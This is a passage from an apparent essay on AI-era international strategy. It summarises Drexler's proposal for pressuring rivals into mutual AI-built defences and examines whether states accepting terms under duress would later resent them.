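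### Pressing a rival into terms that help both sides

Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* proposes using pressure to reach an agreement that protects both sides. In its illustration, two powers that both build stable defences gain 95 each. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the one seeking domination gains 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek domination, either could gain or lose 100.

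Drexler thinks governments choose the last course because they assume mutual defence is technically impossible. He argues that advanced AI could design and build defensive systems on a huge scale, along with ways to verify that they are defensive. The stronger or better-informed side would then press the other to accept these systems. He prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A warning describes what will happen anyway, such as the dangers of an uncontrolled arms race, while a threat is a promise of punishment that the side making it would otherwise have no reason to carry out.

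In Drexler's numbers, a side still does slightly better by seeking domination than by cooperating if its rival cooperates, and much better if its rival is hostile. Each side would therefore need good evidence that the other was not cheating. With that evidence, a small penalty would be enough to deter betrayal, because betrayal gains only 5. If the defences worked as Drexler hopes, the terms would be self-enforcing even after the balance of power changed, unlike those of an early split or a dictated treaty.

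The weaker side may be unable to tell a real offer of mutual defence from a demand to disarm. Drexler writes that a rival signals possible hostile intent if it understands that mutual security is feasible and still rejects it. But the rival might reject the offer because it distrusts the stronger side's inspections. Treating that refusal as hostility could start the arms race that the plan is meant to prevent.

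### Resentment after signing

Few writers on AI strategy discuss whether states that accept terms under duress would resent them later. Forethought mentions duress only as a reason for courts to cancel private contracts. Patell and Guest analyse a rival's fear in detail but not its resentment. Drexler comes closest, writing that no state willingly accepts subordination. He also admits that his payoffs may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land. Mazarr wants the United States to avoid giving the impression that it will use AI to subjugate others.

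More of the discussion is about resentment of the language used before any deal. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". In a letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China would negotiate after Amodei described it as a grave danger.

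This gap matters because the plans for winning first rely on the loser valuing what it receives. In Forethought's example, a loser with 100 units is ten times richer than today but has only 1 percent of the total. The ultimatum experiments suggest that many people would find this insulting, even if they accepted it for lack of a better option. If China had to give up advanced AI while the coalition kept it, the agreement would also be very like the unequal treaties that Chinese schools already teach about.

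Agreeing early to an even split avoids duress, but it could leave the side that pulls ahead resentful. That country would have given away half of what it could have taken, and its politicians could campaign against the leaders who signed. Unlike a defeated state, it could act on the grievance without having to recover first.
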